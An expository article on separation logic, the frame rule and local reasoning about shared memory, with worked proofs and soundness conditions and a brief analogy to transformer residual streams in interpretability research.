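# Separation logic, the frame rule and local reasoning about shared memory

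## Why does shared memory make it hard to reason about one component at a time?

Separation logic is a method for proving that computer programs meet their specifications. It extends Hoare logic, an older system of rules for such proofs, to programs whose parts can access and change the same memory. According to Pulte's 2023–24 Cambridge lecture *Hoare logic*, John Reynolds proposed separation logic in 2000, and Peter O'Hearn and Hongseok Yang developed it further around 2001. Its central rule, the frame rule, lets a programmer prove something about a procedure by describing only the memory that the procedure uses. A programmer who rewrites a procedure should then have to recheck only that procedure, not the whole program.

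Researchers who study the inside of neural networks would also like to reason about one component at a time. They face a similar obstacle because the parts of a network exchange information through shared storage. The obstacle is easiest to see in very small programs.

### Variables, heap and pointers

A program's state has two parts. The store gives each variable a value. The heap is a finite table that maps addresses, which are whole numbers, to their contents. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic* (2002), likens the store to a processor's registers and the heap to its addressable memory. The command x := 5 changes the variable x. The command [x] := 5 leaves x unchanged and puts 5 into the cell whose address is the value of x. The command y := [x] copies the contents of that cell into y. Two more commands allocate and dispose of cells. A program that reads, writes or disposes of an address missing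 from the heap faults and aborts.

A pointer is a value that a program uses as an address. Pulte stores the list 12, 99, 37 in six cells, with the variable HEAD holding the address 10. Cell 10 contains the first element, 12, and cell 11 contains 7, the address of the next element. Cells 7 and 8 contain 99 and 121. Cells 121 and 122 contain 37 and 0, and the 0 marks the end of the list. If another variable, x, also holds 7, the command [x] := 50 writes 50 to cell 7 and changes the list to 12, 50, 37, although the command mentions neither HEAD nor the list. Programmers call it aliasing when two names or pointers refer to the same memory cell, as the variable x and the link in cell 11 do here.

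### The Hoare triple and the rule of constancy

Alan Turing argued about the correctness of a program by means of assertions, statements about its state, as early as 1949. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare made formal systems of the idea in the 1960s, as O'Hearn recounts in *Separation Logic* (2019), a review article that shares its title with Reynolds's paper. The unit of Hoare's system is the triple {P} C {Q}, the claim that if P holds before the command C runs, Q holds when it finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A small case is

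{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}

Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards from the postcondition. It replaces x in x = 4 with the expression on the right of the assignment, which gives x + 1 = 4. This condition must hold before the assignment, and x = 3 implies it, so the triple is valid. In its usual form, the triple covers only runs that terminate. Separation logic also requires that C does not fault.

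Suppose the program also has a variable y with the value 3. Obviously y is still 3 after x := x + 1, and Hoare logic has a rule for such cases, the rule of constancy (∧ means "and"):

from {P} C {Q} infer {P ∧ R} C {Q ∧ R}, provided that C modifies no variable that occurs in R.

With y = 3 as R, the small triple becomes {x = 3 ∧ y = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4 ∧ y = 3}. One can check the proviso without understanding what C does, by listing every variable that some command in its text may assign to. The list can include variables that don't change, since it covers both branches of a conditional even though only one will run, but it never omits a variable that does change.

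Pulte shows why this rule matters. Suppose one person proves {P} C₁ {Q} and another proves {R} C₂ {S}, each without looking at the other's command. If C₁ modifies no variable in R, then R still holds when C₂ starts, provided it held before C₁ ran. If C₂ modifies no variable in Q, then Q still holds when C₂ finishes. Under both conditions, the two proofs combine into {P ∧ R} C₁; C₂ {Q ∧ S}, and neither has to be reworked. Reynolds calls the rule vital for scalability, and it is hard to see how proofs about long programs could do without something like it.

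### Two cells

The rule holds for a simple language in which different variable names stand for different pieces of storage. It depends on that fact, but two different variables can hold the same address. The assertion x ↪ 3 means that the heap has a cell at address x containing 3, whatever else the heap may hold. Suppose that y ↪ 3 holds and the program runs [x] := 7. Then y ↪ 3 still holds only if x and y are different addresses.

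Suppose the cell at address y contains 3, and a command stores 7 in the cell at address x. If x is 10 and y is 42, the command changes cell 10, and cell 42 still contains 3. If x and y are both 42, the same command replaces the 3 with 7, because x and y refer to the same cell.

The rule of constancy gives the wrong answer here, even with its proviso. The command [x] := 7 assigns to no variable, so the proviso holds for every assertion R, including y ↪ 3, and the rule would let a prover conclude that y ↪ 3 always survives. Pulte gives another example, the command [37] := 42 with the assertion Y ↪ 0. When Y is 37, the conclusion would require 0 to equal 42. The rule would be sound if R could mention only variables and not the heap. But it could then not be used to show that any fact about a list or tree survives, and proofs about such programs consist mostly of those facts.

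Sometimes the contents of two cells show that they are different cells. If the precondition is that cell x contains 5 and cell y contains 3, x and y cannot be the same cell. Chajed, in *Separation Logic (theory)*, a set of course notes from 2025, has an exercise whose solution relies on this inference, and reminds students that they should have made it. But the inference works only when the contents are known and different, and a procedure that overwrites a cell usually doesn't depend on what the cell contained before.

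Looking at the values in data structures doesn't reveal the sharing either. Suppose x points to the list [2], y points to a list [3, 2] whose second cell is the one x points to, and z points to a list [10, 2] with its own copy of the 2. A procedure that receives x and writes 5 into its first cell changes y's list to [3, 5] and leaves z's list unchanged. An assertion that gave only the three sequences of numbers before the call would not have shown that the call could change y's list but not z's.

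### What the inequalities cost

The older remedy is to say outright which pointers differ. The triple

{x ↪ 1 ∧ x ≠ y ∧ y ↪ 3} [x] := 7 {x ↪ 7 ∧ y ↪ 3}

is valid, and it stays valid if the precondition asserts merely that cell x exists, since x ≠ y now does the work. With two pointers this is no hardship. But n pointers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten pointers that must not alias need 45 inequalities, an eleventh brings ten more, and a hundred need 4,950. A prover must also carry them from step to step, and establish them afresh whenever a pointer variable receives a new value. Pulte's verdict is that the method "quickly becomes unmanageable", because any cell may have changed unless the precondition rules it out.

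Inequalities between variables are not even enough once the program handles lists, whose length the prover does not know in advance. Reynolds takes a program that reverses a list in place. It walks down the list i and turns each link to point back at j, the part already reversed. The proof needs an invariant, an assertion that holds each time round the loop. The natural one is that i and j are lists, and that reversing what remains in i and appending j gives the reverse of the original list. This is too weak, because if the two lists shared a cell, changing a link in i could corrupt j. So Reynolds has to define what it means to reach an address by following links, and add to the invariant that nothing except nil, the end marker, is reachable from both i and j.

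Reynolds then supposes that memory also holds a third list, x, which the loop doesn't use. To prove that the loop leaves x unchanged, the invariant needs another clause, saying that only nil is reachable both from x and from either i or j. The proof of a five-command program now mentions a list that the program never touches, and it would have to mention every other list that a caller needed to keep intact. Reynolds remarks that this is the trivial case, in which all sharing is forbidden.

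Rod Burstall in the 1970s, and Richard Bornat later, removed many of the inequalities by giving each field of a record its own heap, so that a write to the "next" field of one record could not change the "element" field of any other. Two "next" fields could still be the same cell. The older method was sound, and proofs about pointers were possible before separation logic. In a passage that O'Hearn quotes, one of the logic's founding papers says that adequate rules for pointers were available in principle, but describes a mismatch between programmers' simple intuitions about what a pointer operation does and the complicated formal account of it. For example, a programmer thinks of [x] := 7 as changing one cell, but the proof has to discuss all the cells.

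### The frame problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence had met a version of this difficulty decades earlier. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted to describe actions in logic so that a machine could prove that a plan would work. One of their plans was to look up a person's number in the telephone book and then dial it. Their first set of premises did not imply that a conversation would follow, because nothing in them guaranteed that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add those facts by hand. With n actions and m facts that can vary from one situation to the next, they might have to write mn statements that a particular action does not change a particular fact. Twenty actions and fifty facts would require a thousand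 such statements. They called this the frame problem.

They sketched one solution, which was to attach the changeable facts to a "frame" and describe each action by the facts it changes, with all others presumed to stay the same. They observed that if an action is an assignment to a variable, the general properties of assignments imply that the other variables keep their values. The rule of constancy covers this case, but it does not hold in general for programs that assign through pointers.

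In artificial intelligence, Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980 that a reasoner assume by default that a fact persists unless there is evidence to the contrary. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, describes how the proposal remained suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. Such a default is not enough by itself for a proof about [x] := 7. Without information about whether x equals y, a reasoner would assume that y ↪ 3 still holds after the assignment, which is false whenever x = y. That may be acceptable in planning, where a guess can be revised, but a program proof must show that the triple holds in every state.

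Reiter later studied the problem as it arises in software, first in a conference paper, *"And nothing else"*, and then at length in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995). The 1995 paper argues that specifications made of a precondition and a postcondition become long, cumbersome and hard to change because they cannot express that a procedure changes nothing else. For example, the postcondition x ↪ 7 describes the intended effect of a procedure that should set one cell to 7, but a procedure that also erases the rest of the heap satisfies it too. To exclude that, the specification must list what stays the same, and the list goes out of date as soon as a colleague adds a data structure elsewhere in the program. The paper describes the problem as particularly acute in object-oriented programs, where one class inherits and extends the specification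 of another.

Aliasing adds a second difficulty. Even if a specification could express "changes the cell at x and nothing else", the caller would still have to determine whether x and y refer to the same cell. Separation logic has to deal with both difficulties at once. O'Hearn reports that the frame rule is named in homage to the frame problem.

### One vector that every layer changes

A neural network has no pointers, but its parts do share storage. Its activations are the numbers it computes while it processes an input. Most current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one long vector of activations, the residual stream, for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

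h′ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP_ℓ(h′)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the residual stream that enters the layer. Attn_ℓ is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, distinguish the two by access, since a head reads the streams at its own and all earlier positions, while an MLP layer reads only the stream at its own. Both add their results to the stream at their own position. Apart from a rescaling step that the equations omit, the stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far, and a later layer may read any of it.

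A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a word refers to a colour. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the activations and measure its strength by how far the activation vector extends in that direction. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Unlike heap addresses, which are either equal or distinct, two directions can overlap slightly, and the residual stream has no preferred axes that would divide it into cells.

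In programs, the problem is to prove something about one procedure without discussing the memory cells it does not use. The similar question for an attention head or an MLP layer is whether it depends on and changes only an identifiable part of the activations. If so, what researchers establish about it holds whatever the rest of the activations contain.

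## How does the frame rule let a proof ignore the rest of memory?

The rule of constancy fails for pointers because x ↪ 3 ∧ y ↪ 3 can be true when x and y point to the same cell. Separation logic keeps the rule's form but replaces ∧ with the separating conjunction, ∗. Two assertions joined by ∗ must hold for separate parts of the heap, so a proof no longer has to list which pointers differ.

### Assertions about part of the heap

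Separation logic adds these assertions to those of ordinary logic:

- emp means that the heap has no cells.
- x ↦ v means that the heap consists of exactly one cell, at address x, and that this cell contains v.
- P ∗ Q means that the heap splits into two parts with no cell in common, and that P holds for one part and Q for the other.

The heap in these definitions is usually only a fragment of the program's memory. O'Hearn (2012), in *A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)*, calls such a fragment a heaplet and advises readers to think of every assertion as describing one. The arrow ↦ is stricter than the earlier ↪, because x ↪ v is short for x ↦ v ∗ true, where true holds for any heap.

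Suppose x is 10 and y is 42, and the heap consists of cells 10 and 42, both containing 3. Then x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3 is true, because the heap can be split into two parts, with cell 10 satisfying x ↦ 3 and cell 42 satisfying y ↦ 3. If x and y were both 42, the formula would be false for every heap, since cell 42 cannot be in both parts. The formula therefore implies that x and y differ. Ordinary conjunction, x ↦ 3 ∧ y ↦ 3, instead implies that x = y, because the same heap must consist of a single cell at x and also of a single cell at y.

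Some inferences that are valid for ordinary conjunction therefore fail for ∗. P does not imply P ∗ P, since x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 3 is never true. P ∗ Q does not imply P either, because a heap with two cells does not satisfy x ↦ 3. Even x ↦ 1 ∗ ¬(x ↦ 1) can be true, because the two halves describe different parts of the heap. The connective splits the heap but not the store, so x and y have the same values in both parts.

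A cell in one part may point to a cell in the other. O'Hearn's example is x ↦ y ∗ y ↦ x, which is true when cell 10 contains 42 and cell 42 contains 10. The two cells are separate even though they form a cycle.

The new notation is also much shorter. Without it, stating that ten pointers do not alias takes 45 inequalities. If x ↦ – means that x points to a cell with some content, then x₁ ↦ – ∗ x₂ ↦ – ∗ … ∗ x₁₀ ↦ – implies all 45, and an eleventh pointer adds one term.

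### The small axioms

The logic has one axiom for each command that works on the heap. In their simplest form, with x and y as different variables, and v as a value that does not depend on the variable that the command assigns to, they are:

- Write: {x ↦ –} [x] := v {x ↦ v}
- Read: {x ↦ v} y := [x] {y = v ∧ x ↦ v}
- Allocate: {emp} x := cons(v) {x ↦ v}
- Free: {x ↦ –} dispose x {emp}

The command x := cons(v) creates a cell at some unused address, puts v into it and stores the address in x. The allocation axiom starts with no cells and ends with one, and the axiom for dispose does the reverse.

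Reading needs a more general axiom as well, because a program that follows a chain of pointers may run x := [x], which overwrites its only copy of the old address. The axiom uses m for the old value of x. If x is m and cell m contains n before the read, then afterwards x is n and cell m still contains n.

The axioms also prevent proofs about programs that misuse memory. After dispose x, the assertion is emp, but the write axiom requires x ↦ –. Starting from x ↦ –, we therefore can't prove anything about the program dispose x; [x] := 7, which is correct because the program faults. A proof about a program that disposes of the same cell twice fails for the same reason.

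According to O'Hearn's 2019 review, people new to these axioms can be shocked by how simple they are, since earlier accounts of a write had to describe its effects on whole graphs of cells. Hongseok Yang showed in his doctoral thesis that the axioms, together with the frame rule and a few general rules of Hoare logic, are enough to derive every true triple about these commands, provided that the prover can determine which assertions imply which others.

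Another connective, separating implication, helps in some derivations. The formula P −∗ Q holds for a heap if adding any separate heap that satisfies P produces a heap that satisfies Q. With it, a prover can write the weakest precondition of [x] := v for any postcondition Q as x ↦ – ∗ (x ↦ v −∗ Q).

### The frame rule and the two cells

An axiom about one cell would be of little use in a program with thousands of them. The frame rule extends it to larger heaps:

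from {P} C {Q} infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C modifies no variable that occurs in R.

The frame rule is the rule of constancy with ∗ in place of ∧ and the same proviso. The assertion R is the frame, which O'Hearn (2015), in *From Categorical Logic to Facebook Engineering*, compares to the part of an animated picture that stays still while the figures move. The rule is sound because a valid triple guarantees that C does not fault on the heap described by P, and C would fault if it used any other existing cell.

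The example with two cells now comes out right. The write axiom gives {x ↦ –} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7}. With y ↦ 3 as the frame, the rule yields

{x ↦ – ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7 ∗ y ↦ 3}

When x is 10 and y is 42, this triple guarantees that cell 42 still contains 3. When x and y are both 42, no heap satisfies the precondition, so the triple does not cover that case.

The proof must still establish the precondition, which often follows from the program's own memory allocations. Suppose a program runs x := cons(5); y := cons(3), starting from emp. The first allocation gives x ↦ 5. For the second, the prover takes x ↦ 5 as the frame and applies the allocation axiom to the empty remainder, which gives x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 3. The two cells are separate because a new cell never has an address already in use, and the ∗ expresses this without an explicit inequality between x and y.

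The proviso about variables still matters. Suppose x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 3 holds and the program runs y := [x]. The command changes no cell, but it sets y to 5, so y is no longer the address of the cell that contains 3. If y ↦ 3 were allowed as the frame, the rule would falsely conclude that y ↦ 3 still holds. The proviso forbids this frame because it mentions y, which the command modifies. In *Scalable Specification and Reasoning*, O'Hearn calls it an embarrassment that the logic handles the heap more cleanly than it handles simple variables.

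The frame rule supports what O'Hearn calls the principle of local reasoning. A programmer should be able to understand and specify a program by considering only the cells it accesses, and "the value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged". Reynolds (2009), in *An Introduction to Separation Logic*, calls a specification local if its precondition describes only cells in the command's footprint. The small axioms are local. A caller who knows about more memory adds it as a frame, and the person who wrote the specification need not know what that memory contains.

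### Lists and trees

Programs seldom come with a fixed number of cells, so a prover needs assertions for structures of any size. Separation logic defines them inductively. Let i ↦ a, j stand for (i ↦ a) ∗ (i + 1 ↦ j), two adjacent cells. With ε for the empty sequence and a·α for the sequence that starts with a and continues with α, the definition of a list is

list ε i means emp ∧ i = nil

list (a·α) i means that, for some j, i ↦ a, j ∗ list α j

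The list 12, 99, 37 from Pulte's lecture, which starts at address 10, unfolds into

10 ↦ 12, 7 ∗ 7 ↦ 99, 121 ∗ 121 ↦ 37, 0

with 0 as nil. The formula describes the list's six cells and no others. It also rules out a cycle. If the last link led back to address 10, the definition would require cell 10 a second time, in a part of the heap that does not contain it.

The definition of a binary tree is similar. If each node consists of two cells that hold pointers to its left and right subtrees, then

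tree(p) means that either p = nil ∧ emp, or, for some x and y, p ↦ x, y ∗ tree(x) ∗ tree(y)

The ∗ after the root's cells excludes cycles, and the ∗ between the subtrees prevents them from sharing nodes. If ∧ joined the subtrees instead, we could not use the frame rule to prove that one stays unchanged while a procedure changes the other. Because an empty tree satisfies emp, tree(p) is true only of a heap that contains exactly the tree's cells.

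This predicate describes a tree's shape but not its data, which is enough to specify a procedure that frees a tree but not one that copies it. O'Hearn points out that a procedure that rotated the tree while copying it would still satisfy a specification with tree(p) before and tree(p) ∗ tree(q) after. To exclude that, the prover adds a second argument to the predicate, giving tree(p, τ), where τ is the mathematical tree that the cells represent, and requires the same τ for the original and the copy.

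### Freeing a tree

O'Hearn's standard example is a recursive procedure, DispTree, that frees every node of a tree. He writes it with records that have left and right fields. With two adjacent cells per node, it becomes:

```
procedure DispTree(p)
  local i, j;
  if p ≠ nil then
    i := [p];  j := [p + 1];
    DispTree(i);
    DispTree(j);
    dispose p;  dispose (p + 1)
```

Its whole specification is

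{tree(p)} DispTree(p) {emp}

If p is nil, the procedure does nothing, and tree(p) already implies emp. Otherwise the definition of tree unfolds into a root and two separate subtrees, and the proof goes through the body command by command. The column on the right shows the frame at each call and each dispose:

```
{ p ↦ x, y ∗ tree(x) ∗ tree(y) }
i := [p];  j := [p + 1];
{ p ↦ i, j ∗ tree(i) ∗ tree(j) }
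DispTree(i);                        frame: p ↦ i, j ∗ tree(j)
{ p ↦ i, j ∗ tree(j) }
DispTree(j);                        frame: p ↦ i, j
{ p ↦ i, j }
dispose p;                          frame: p + 1 ↦ j
{ p + 1 ↦ j }
dispose (p + 1)
{ emp }
```

At the call DispTree(i), the specification of the procedure, with i for p, is {tree(i)} DispTree(i) {emp}. The program's state at that point includes more than tree(i), so the specification does not fit as it stands. The frame rule adds the missing part, the root and the right subtree, to both sides:

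{tree(i) ∗ p ↦ i, j ∗ tree(j)} DispTree(i) {emp ∗ p ↦ i, j ∗ tree(j)}

Since emp ∗ P is equivalent to P, we can drop the emp. At the call DispTree(j), the left subtree no longer exists, so the frame is just the root. The proviso holds at both calls because each call has its own local variables and so doesn't change the caller's p, i or j.

Suppose the root of a small tree occupies cells 10 and 11, its left child cells 20 and 21, and its right child cells 30 and 31. The children's four cells all contain nil. The call on the left child starts with cells 20 and 21 as its heaplet and cells 10, 11, 30 and 31 as the frame. It removes cells 20 and 21, leaving four cells in the heap. The call on the right child then removes cells 30 and 31, with cells 10 and 11 as the frame, and the last two commands remove the root. Cell 10 still contains 20 after the left child is removed. The assertion p ↦ i,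 j allows this because it specifies only what the root's cells contain, not whether the addresses in them are still in use.

The proof assumes that the two inner calls meet the specification it is proving. This is the usual way to handle recursion in Hoare logic. It isn't circular, because the triple covers only runs that terminate. In such a run the calls nest to a finite depth, so the argument is an induction on that depth. The proof is the same ten or so lines however large the right subtree is.

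### The same proof without the frame rule

O'Hearn also tries to specify DispTree in the older style, with a predicate reach(p, n) for "following links from p leads to n" and a predicate for cells that exist. His first attempt is

{tree(p) ∧ reach(p, n)} DispTree(p) {¬allocated(n)}

Under this specification, any node n that was in the tree has been freed afterwards. The procedure meets the specification, but the specification is too weak to prove that it does. After the call DispTree(i), the prover needs to know that j still points to a tree. The specification doesn't rule out that the call damaged the right subtree, perhaps by creating a cycle in it or freeing some of its nodes, so the proof cannot continue to the call DispTree(j).

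Frame axioms repair the specification by stating explicitly what the procedure leaves unchanged. O'Hearn's amended specification also requires that any existing cell outside the tree keep its contents, and that any address not in use before the call still be unused after it. To apply this at DispTree(i), a prover would have to show that no link leads from i to the root or into the right subtree, then show that all those cells keep their contents through the call, and reconstruct the tree from them. O'Hearn believes the amended specification is strong enough, but says he has never attempted the proof.

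He objects only that the specification has to cover unreachable cells and unused addresses, which have nothing to do with freeing a tree. This is a fair objection to the notation rather than to Hoare logic, because the facts about the rest of memory are the same in both proofs.

### Reversing a list in place

The frame rule shortens Reynolds's list reversal as well. The loop body is k := [i + 1]; [i + 1] := j; j := i; i := k, where i is the part of the list still to be reversed and j the part already done. Write α₀ for the original sequence, rev for reversal and · for joining two sequences. In the older style, the invariant is that, for some α and β,

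list α i ∧ list β j ∧ rev(α₀) = rev(α)·β ∧ (∀k. reach(i, k) ∧ reach(j, k) ⇒ k = nil)

In separation logic, Reynolds needs only

(list α i ∗ list β j) ∧ rev(α₀) = rev(α)·β

The clause about reachability has gone, because ∗ already keeps the two lists apart. If i is not nil, its list has a first element, a, and a remainder, which from here on is α. One pass through the loop changes the part of the assertion that describes the heap as follows:

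```
{ list (a·α) i ∗ list β j }
k := [i + 1];
{ i ↦ a, k ∗ list α k ∗ list β j }
[i + 1] := j;
{ i ↦ a, j ∗ list α k ∗ list β j }
{ list α k ∗ list (a·β) i }
j := i;  i := k
{ list α i ∗ list (a·β) j }
```

The write changes one cell, and only that cell's term changes in the assertion. The next line regroups the terms, since a node that contains a and points to the list β is the list a·β. For the list 12, 99, 37, the first pass leaves 99, 37 in i and 12 in j. Reversing 99, 37 and appending 12 gives 37, 99, 12, as the invariant requires.

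A third list, x, which the loop never uses, cost the older proof another clause about reachability. In separation logic, the prover leaves the finished proof as it is and applies the frame rule once to its conclusion. If LREV is the whole program, then from {list α i} LREV {list rev(α) j} it follows that

{list α i ∗ list γ x} LREV {list rev(α) j ∗ list γ x}

The program assigns only to i, j and k, so the proviso holds.

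The method works particularly well for lists and trees because their parts are separate. O'Hearn warns that proofs can still become complicated for graph algorithms with a lot of sharing, and his more modest goal is simple proofs for simple programs.

### From Burstall to Reynolds's survey

Reynolds traces the separating conjunction to Rod Burstall's 1972 "distinct nonrepeating tree systems", where the idea was implicit. Reynolds (1999) made it explicit in *Reasoning About Shared Mutable Data Structure*, a talk at Cambridge that September. He called it an "independent conjunction", which is true only when both assertions hold and depend on distinct areas of storage. By his own account, the extension of Hoare logic that he built around it that autumn had flaws.

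Peter O'Hearn and David Pym had meanwhile published the logic of bunched implications, which combines ordinary "and" with a second conjunction, written ∗, that does not let a reasoner duplicate or discard assumptions. Pym interpreted the logic's formulas as statements about resources. P ∗ Q is true of a resource if it can be divided into a part satisfying P and a part satisfying Q. O'Hearn and Ishtiaq connected this work with Reynolds's in *BI as an Assertion Language for Mutable Data Structures* by treating pieces of heap as the resources. They also introduced separating implication.

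Reynolds, and independently Ishtiaq and O'Hearn, first developed a version of the logic in which an assertion that held for a piece of heap also held for every larger piece. In that version, no assertion can mean that the heap is empty, and no one could write the specification of DispTree. Ishtiaq and O'Hearn therefore added a version without this property, which can handle programs that free memory. Reynolds then made addresses ordinary integers, so a program can compute p + 1 and use it as an address.

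O'Hearn devised the frame rule, and he, Reynolds and Yang presented it with the small axioms in 2001. Their *Local Reasoning about Shared Mutable Data Structure* describes the aim as specifications and proofs that are divided according to the areas of memory they concern. Yang's thesis supplied the completeness theorem and a proof of the Schorr–Waite algorithm, which marks the nodes of a graph by temporarily reversing its links. Reynolds's 2002 survey brought these results together under the name separation logic, and at about the same time O'Hearn circulated a note extending the method to concurrent programs.

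## When is the frame rule sound, and what exactly is a footprint?

The frame rule holds for reads, writes and disposals because each of them faults if it uses an existing cell outside the heap described by its precondition. Adding some commands that behave differently would make the rule false. In *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning*, Yang and O'Hearn (2002) identified two conditions on commands and used them to prove the rule sound.

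### Two conditions on commands

Write h₀ • h₁ for the heap made by joining two heaps that have no address in common. The conditions on a command C are:

- Safety monotonicity: if C does not fault on a heap, it does not fault on any larger heap.
- The frame property: if C does not fault on h₀, then every result of running C on h₀ • h₁ has the form h₀′ • h₁, where h₀′ is a possible result of running C on h₀ alone.

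The soundness of the frame rule follows from safety monotonicity and the frame property. Suppose {P} C {Q} is valid and a heap satisfies P ∗ R. Then the heap is h₀ • h₁, with P true of h₀ and R true of h₁. Since the triple is valid, C does not fault on h₀, and by safety monotonicity it does not fault on h₀ • h₁ either. By the frame property, any result is h₀′ • h₁, where h₀′ is a result of running C on h₀ and therefore satisfies Q. R is still true of h₁, because h₁ is unchanged and C changes no variable in R. So the result satisfies Q ∗ R.

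The first step of this argument fails if a triple covers only the runs that finish without a fault. Under that definition, {emp} [x] := 7 {emp} would be valid, because every run from the empty heap faults. With x ↦ 3 as the frame, the rule would then give {x ↦ 3} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 3}, which is false.

The conditions are also necessary. Let P describe exactly the heap h₀, let Q describe exactly the results of running C on h₀, and let R describe exactly h₁. Applying the frame rule to {P} C {Q} with frame R then gives the two conditions, that C is safe on h₀ • h₁ and that each result there consists of h₁ and a result from h₀.

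The frame property requires every result on the larger heap to come from a result on the smaller one, but some results on the smaller heap may be impossible on the larger. Allocation makes this asymmetry necessary, because x := cons(5) may allocate address 42 when run on the empty heap, but not when cell 42 is in use. The choice of address must also be nondeterministic in the theory. If the allocator always returned the lowest free address, say 1 on the empty heap, then {emp} x := cons(5) {x ↦ 5 ∧ x = 1} would be valid. Framing it with 1 ↦ 0 would give a postcondition that no heap satisfies, even though the command runs safely and returns address 2.

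### Commands that break the rule

Suppose a language has a command C that sets b to 1 if address 42 is in use and to 0 if not. Then {emp} C {b = 0 ∧ emp} holds. Adding the frame 42 ↦ 3 would give {42 ↦ 3} C {b = 0 ∧ 42 ↦ 3}, which is false because C sets b to 1 when cell 42 exists. C changes no cell, so the frame rule needs more than a guarantee that commands leave other memory unchanged. The presence of other memory also must not affect a command's possible outcomes, except by ruling some out.

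On a machine with finitely many addresses, an allocator that faults when memory is full violates safety monotonicity, because it is safe on a small heap and unsafe on a larger one. If it returns nil instead, it violates the frame property, because nil was not a possible result on the small heap. The usual theory assumes infinitely many addresses, which avoids the problem. Alternatively, we can model the allocator as a command that may return nil however much memory is free. Its postcondition is then (x = nil ∧ emp) ∨ x ↦ –, which remains correct when a frame fills the memory, but the caller has to test for nil.

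Some operations break the rule more crudely, such as one that sets every cell in the heap to 0. It changes the only cell in a one-cell heap, and if we add a second cell, it changes that too. No precondition about part of the heap could limit its effect to that part. Programmers rarely encounter such an operation because typical languages, including C and Java, give them no way to define it.

### Separation algebras and local functions

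The soundness argument needed only a way to join separate states, so it didn't depend on heaps being tables of addresses. Five years after Yang and O'Hearn's paper, Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang restated the theory in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic* for any resource whose states can be joined this way. They modeled such a resource as a separation algebra, which is a set Σ of states with an empty state u and a partial operation • that joins states. The operation is commutative and associative, and joining u to a state changes nothing. The operation is also cancellative, which means that if σ • a = σ • b, then a = b. Removing a known part σ′ from a state σ therefore leaves only one possible remainder, written σ − σ′.

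Heaps form a separation algebra, in which • joins heaps that share no address. The states of a Petri net, a model of concurrent processes in which tokens move between places, also form one, with • adding up the tokens. A state can also include variables and treat them like heap cells. The command y := [x] then needs y in its own part of the state, so y cannot also occur in the frame. This removes the frame rule's proviso about variables, which O'Hearn had called an embarrassment.

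A command becomes a function f that takes each state σ either to the set of its possible final states or to ⊤, which stands for a fault. The empty set means that the command never terminates. Write p ⊑ q if p is a subset of q or if q is ⊤. The function f is local if, whenever σ′ and σ are separate,

f(σ′ • σ) ⊑ {σ′} ∗ f(σ)

The right-hand side is the set we get by joining σ′ to every outcome of f on σ, or ⊤ if f faults on σ. This means that if an operation is safe on a small state, running it with more state added can produce only the outcomes that were possible before, each with the added state attached unchanged.

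This line implies both of Yang and O'Hearn's conditions. If f does not fault on σ, the right-hand side is not ⊤, so the left-hand side is not ⊤ either, which is safety monotonicity. The frame property holds because every final state on the left must combine σ′ with an outcome of running f on σ. If f faults on σ, the condition holds trivially. Running local functions in sequence, choosing between them or repeating them gives another local function, so justifying the frame rule for a whole language only requires checking that its primitive commands are local.

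Whether a function is local depends on what counts as joining two states. Raza and Gardner (2009), in *Footprints in Local Reasoning*, illustrate this with the integers. Let • be addition, with 0 as the empty state. A function that adds a constant c is local, since (σ′ + σ) + c = σ′ + (σ + c). A function that doubles is not, because doubling 1 + 1 gives 4, but doubling one of the 1s and adding the other gives 3. If • is multiplication, the verdicts are reversed. Doubling is local, since 2(σ′σ) = σ′(2σ), and adding 1 is not, since 2 · 3 + 1 = 7 but 2 · (3 + 1) = 8. (Zero has to be left out in this case, because 0 · a = 0 · b for all a and b, which violates cancellation.)

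### A program whose smallest safe heap is too small

Informally, a command's footprint is the part of the state that the command needs and may change. O'Hearn's first idea was to define it as the smallest states on which the command is safe. The small axioms fit this definition, since [x] := v needs only the cell at x. One would then expect a description of the command on those states to be a complete specification, meaning that every true triple about the command follows from it and the frame rule.

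Yang found that this is false. Raza and Gardner demonstrate the problem with a program that allocates a cell and immediately frees it:

x := cons(0); dispose x

The smallest heap on which this program is safe is the empty one, and there it satisfies {emp} C {emp}. If cell 42 contains 3 beforehand, the frame rule gives

{42 ↦ 3} C {42 ↦ 3}

This is true, but the program also satisfies a stronger triple:

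{42 ↦ 3} C {42 ↦ 3 ∧ x ≠ 42}

Cell 42 was in use, so the new cell could not have been cell 42, and x still holds the new cell's address after the program frees that cell. This triple does not follow from {emp} C {emp}, because on the empty heap x can end up as any address, including 42, and the frame rule adds no information about x.

A prover who can see the program's two commands can show that x ≠ 42 when the program ends. With cell 42 as the frame, the assertion after the allocation is x ↦ 0 ∗ 42 ↦ 3, which implies x ≠ 42, and this remains true after the disposal. The prover loses this information only when working from a summary of the whole program in terms of its smallest safe heap instead of the program's text, as a caller normally would.

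Yang's original example makes the loss clearer. After freeing the cell, his program sets z to 0 if x is 1 and to 1 otherwise, and then resets x. If the program starts on the empty heap, z may end up as 0 or 1, but if cell 1 is already in use, z must be 1. The final value of z, an ordinary variable, therefore depends on a cell that the program never reads or writes.

### Footprints as states with new behaviour

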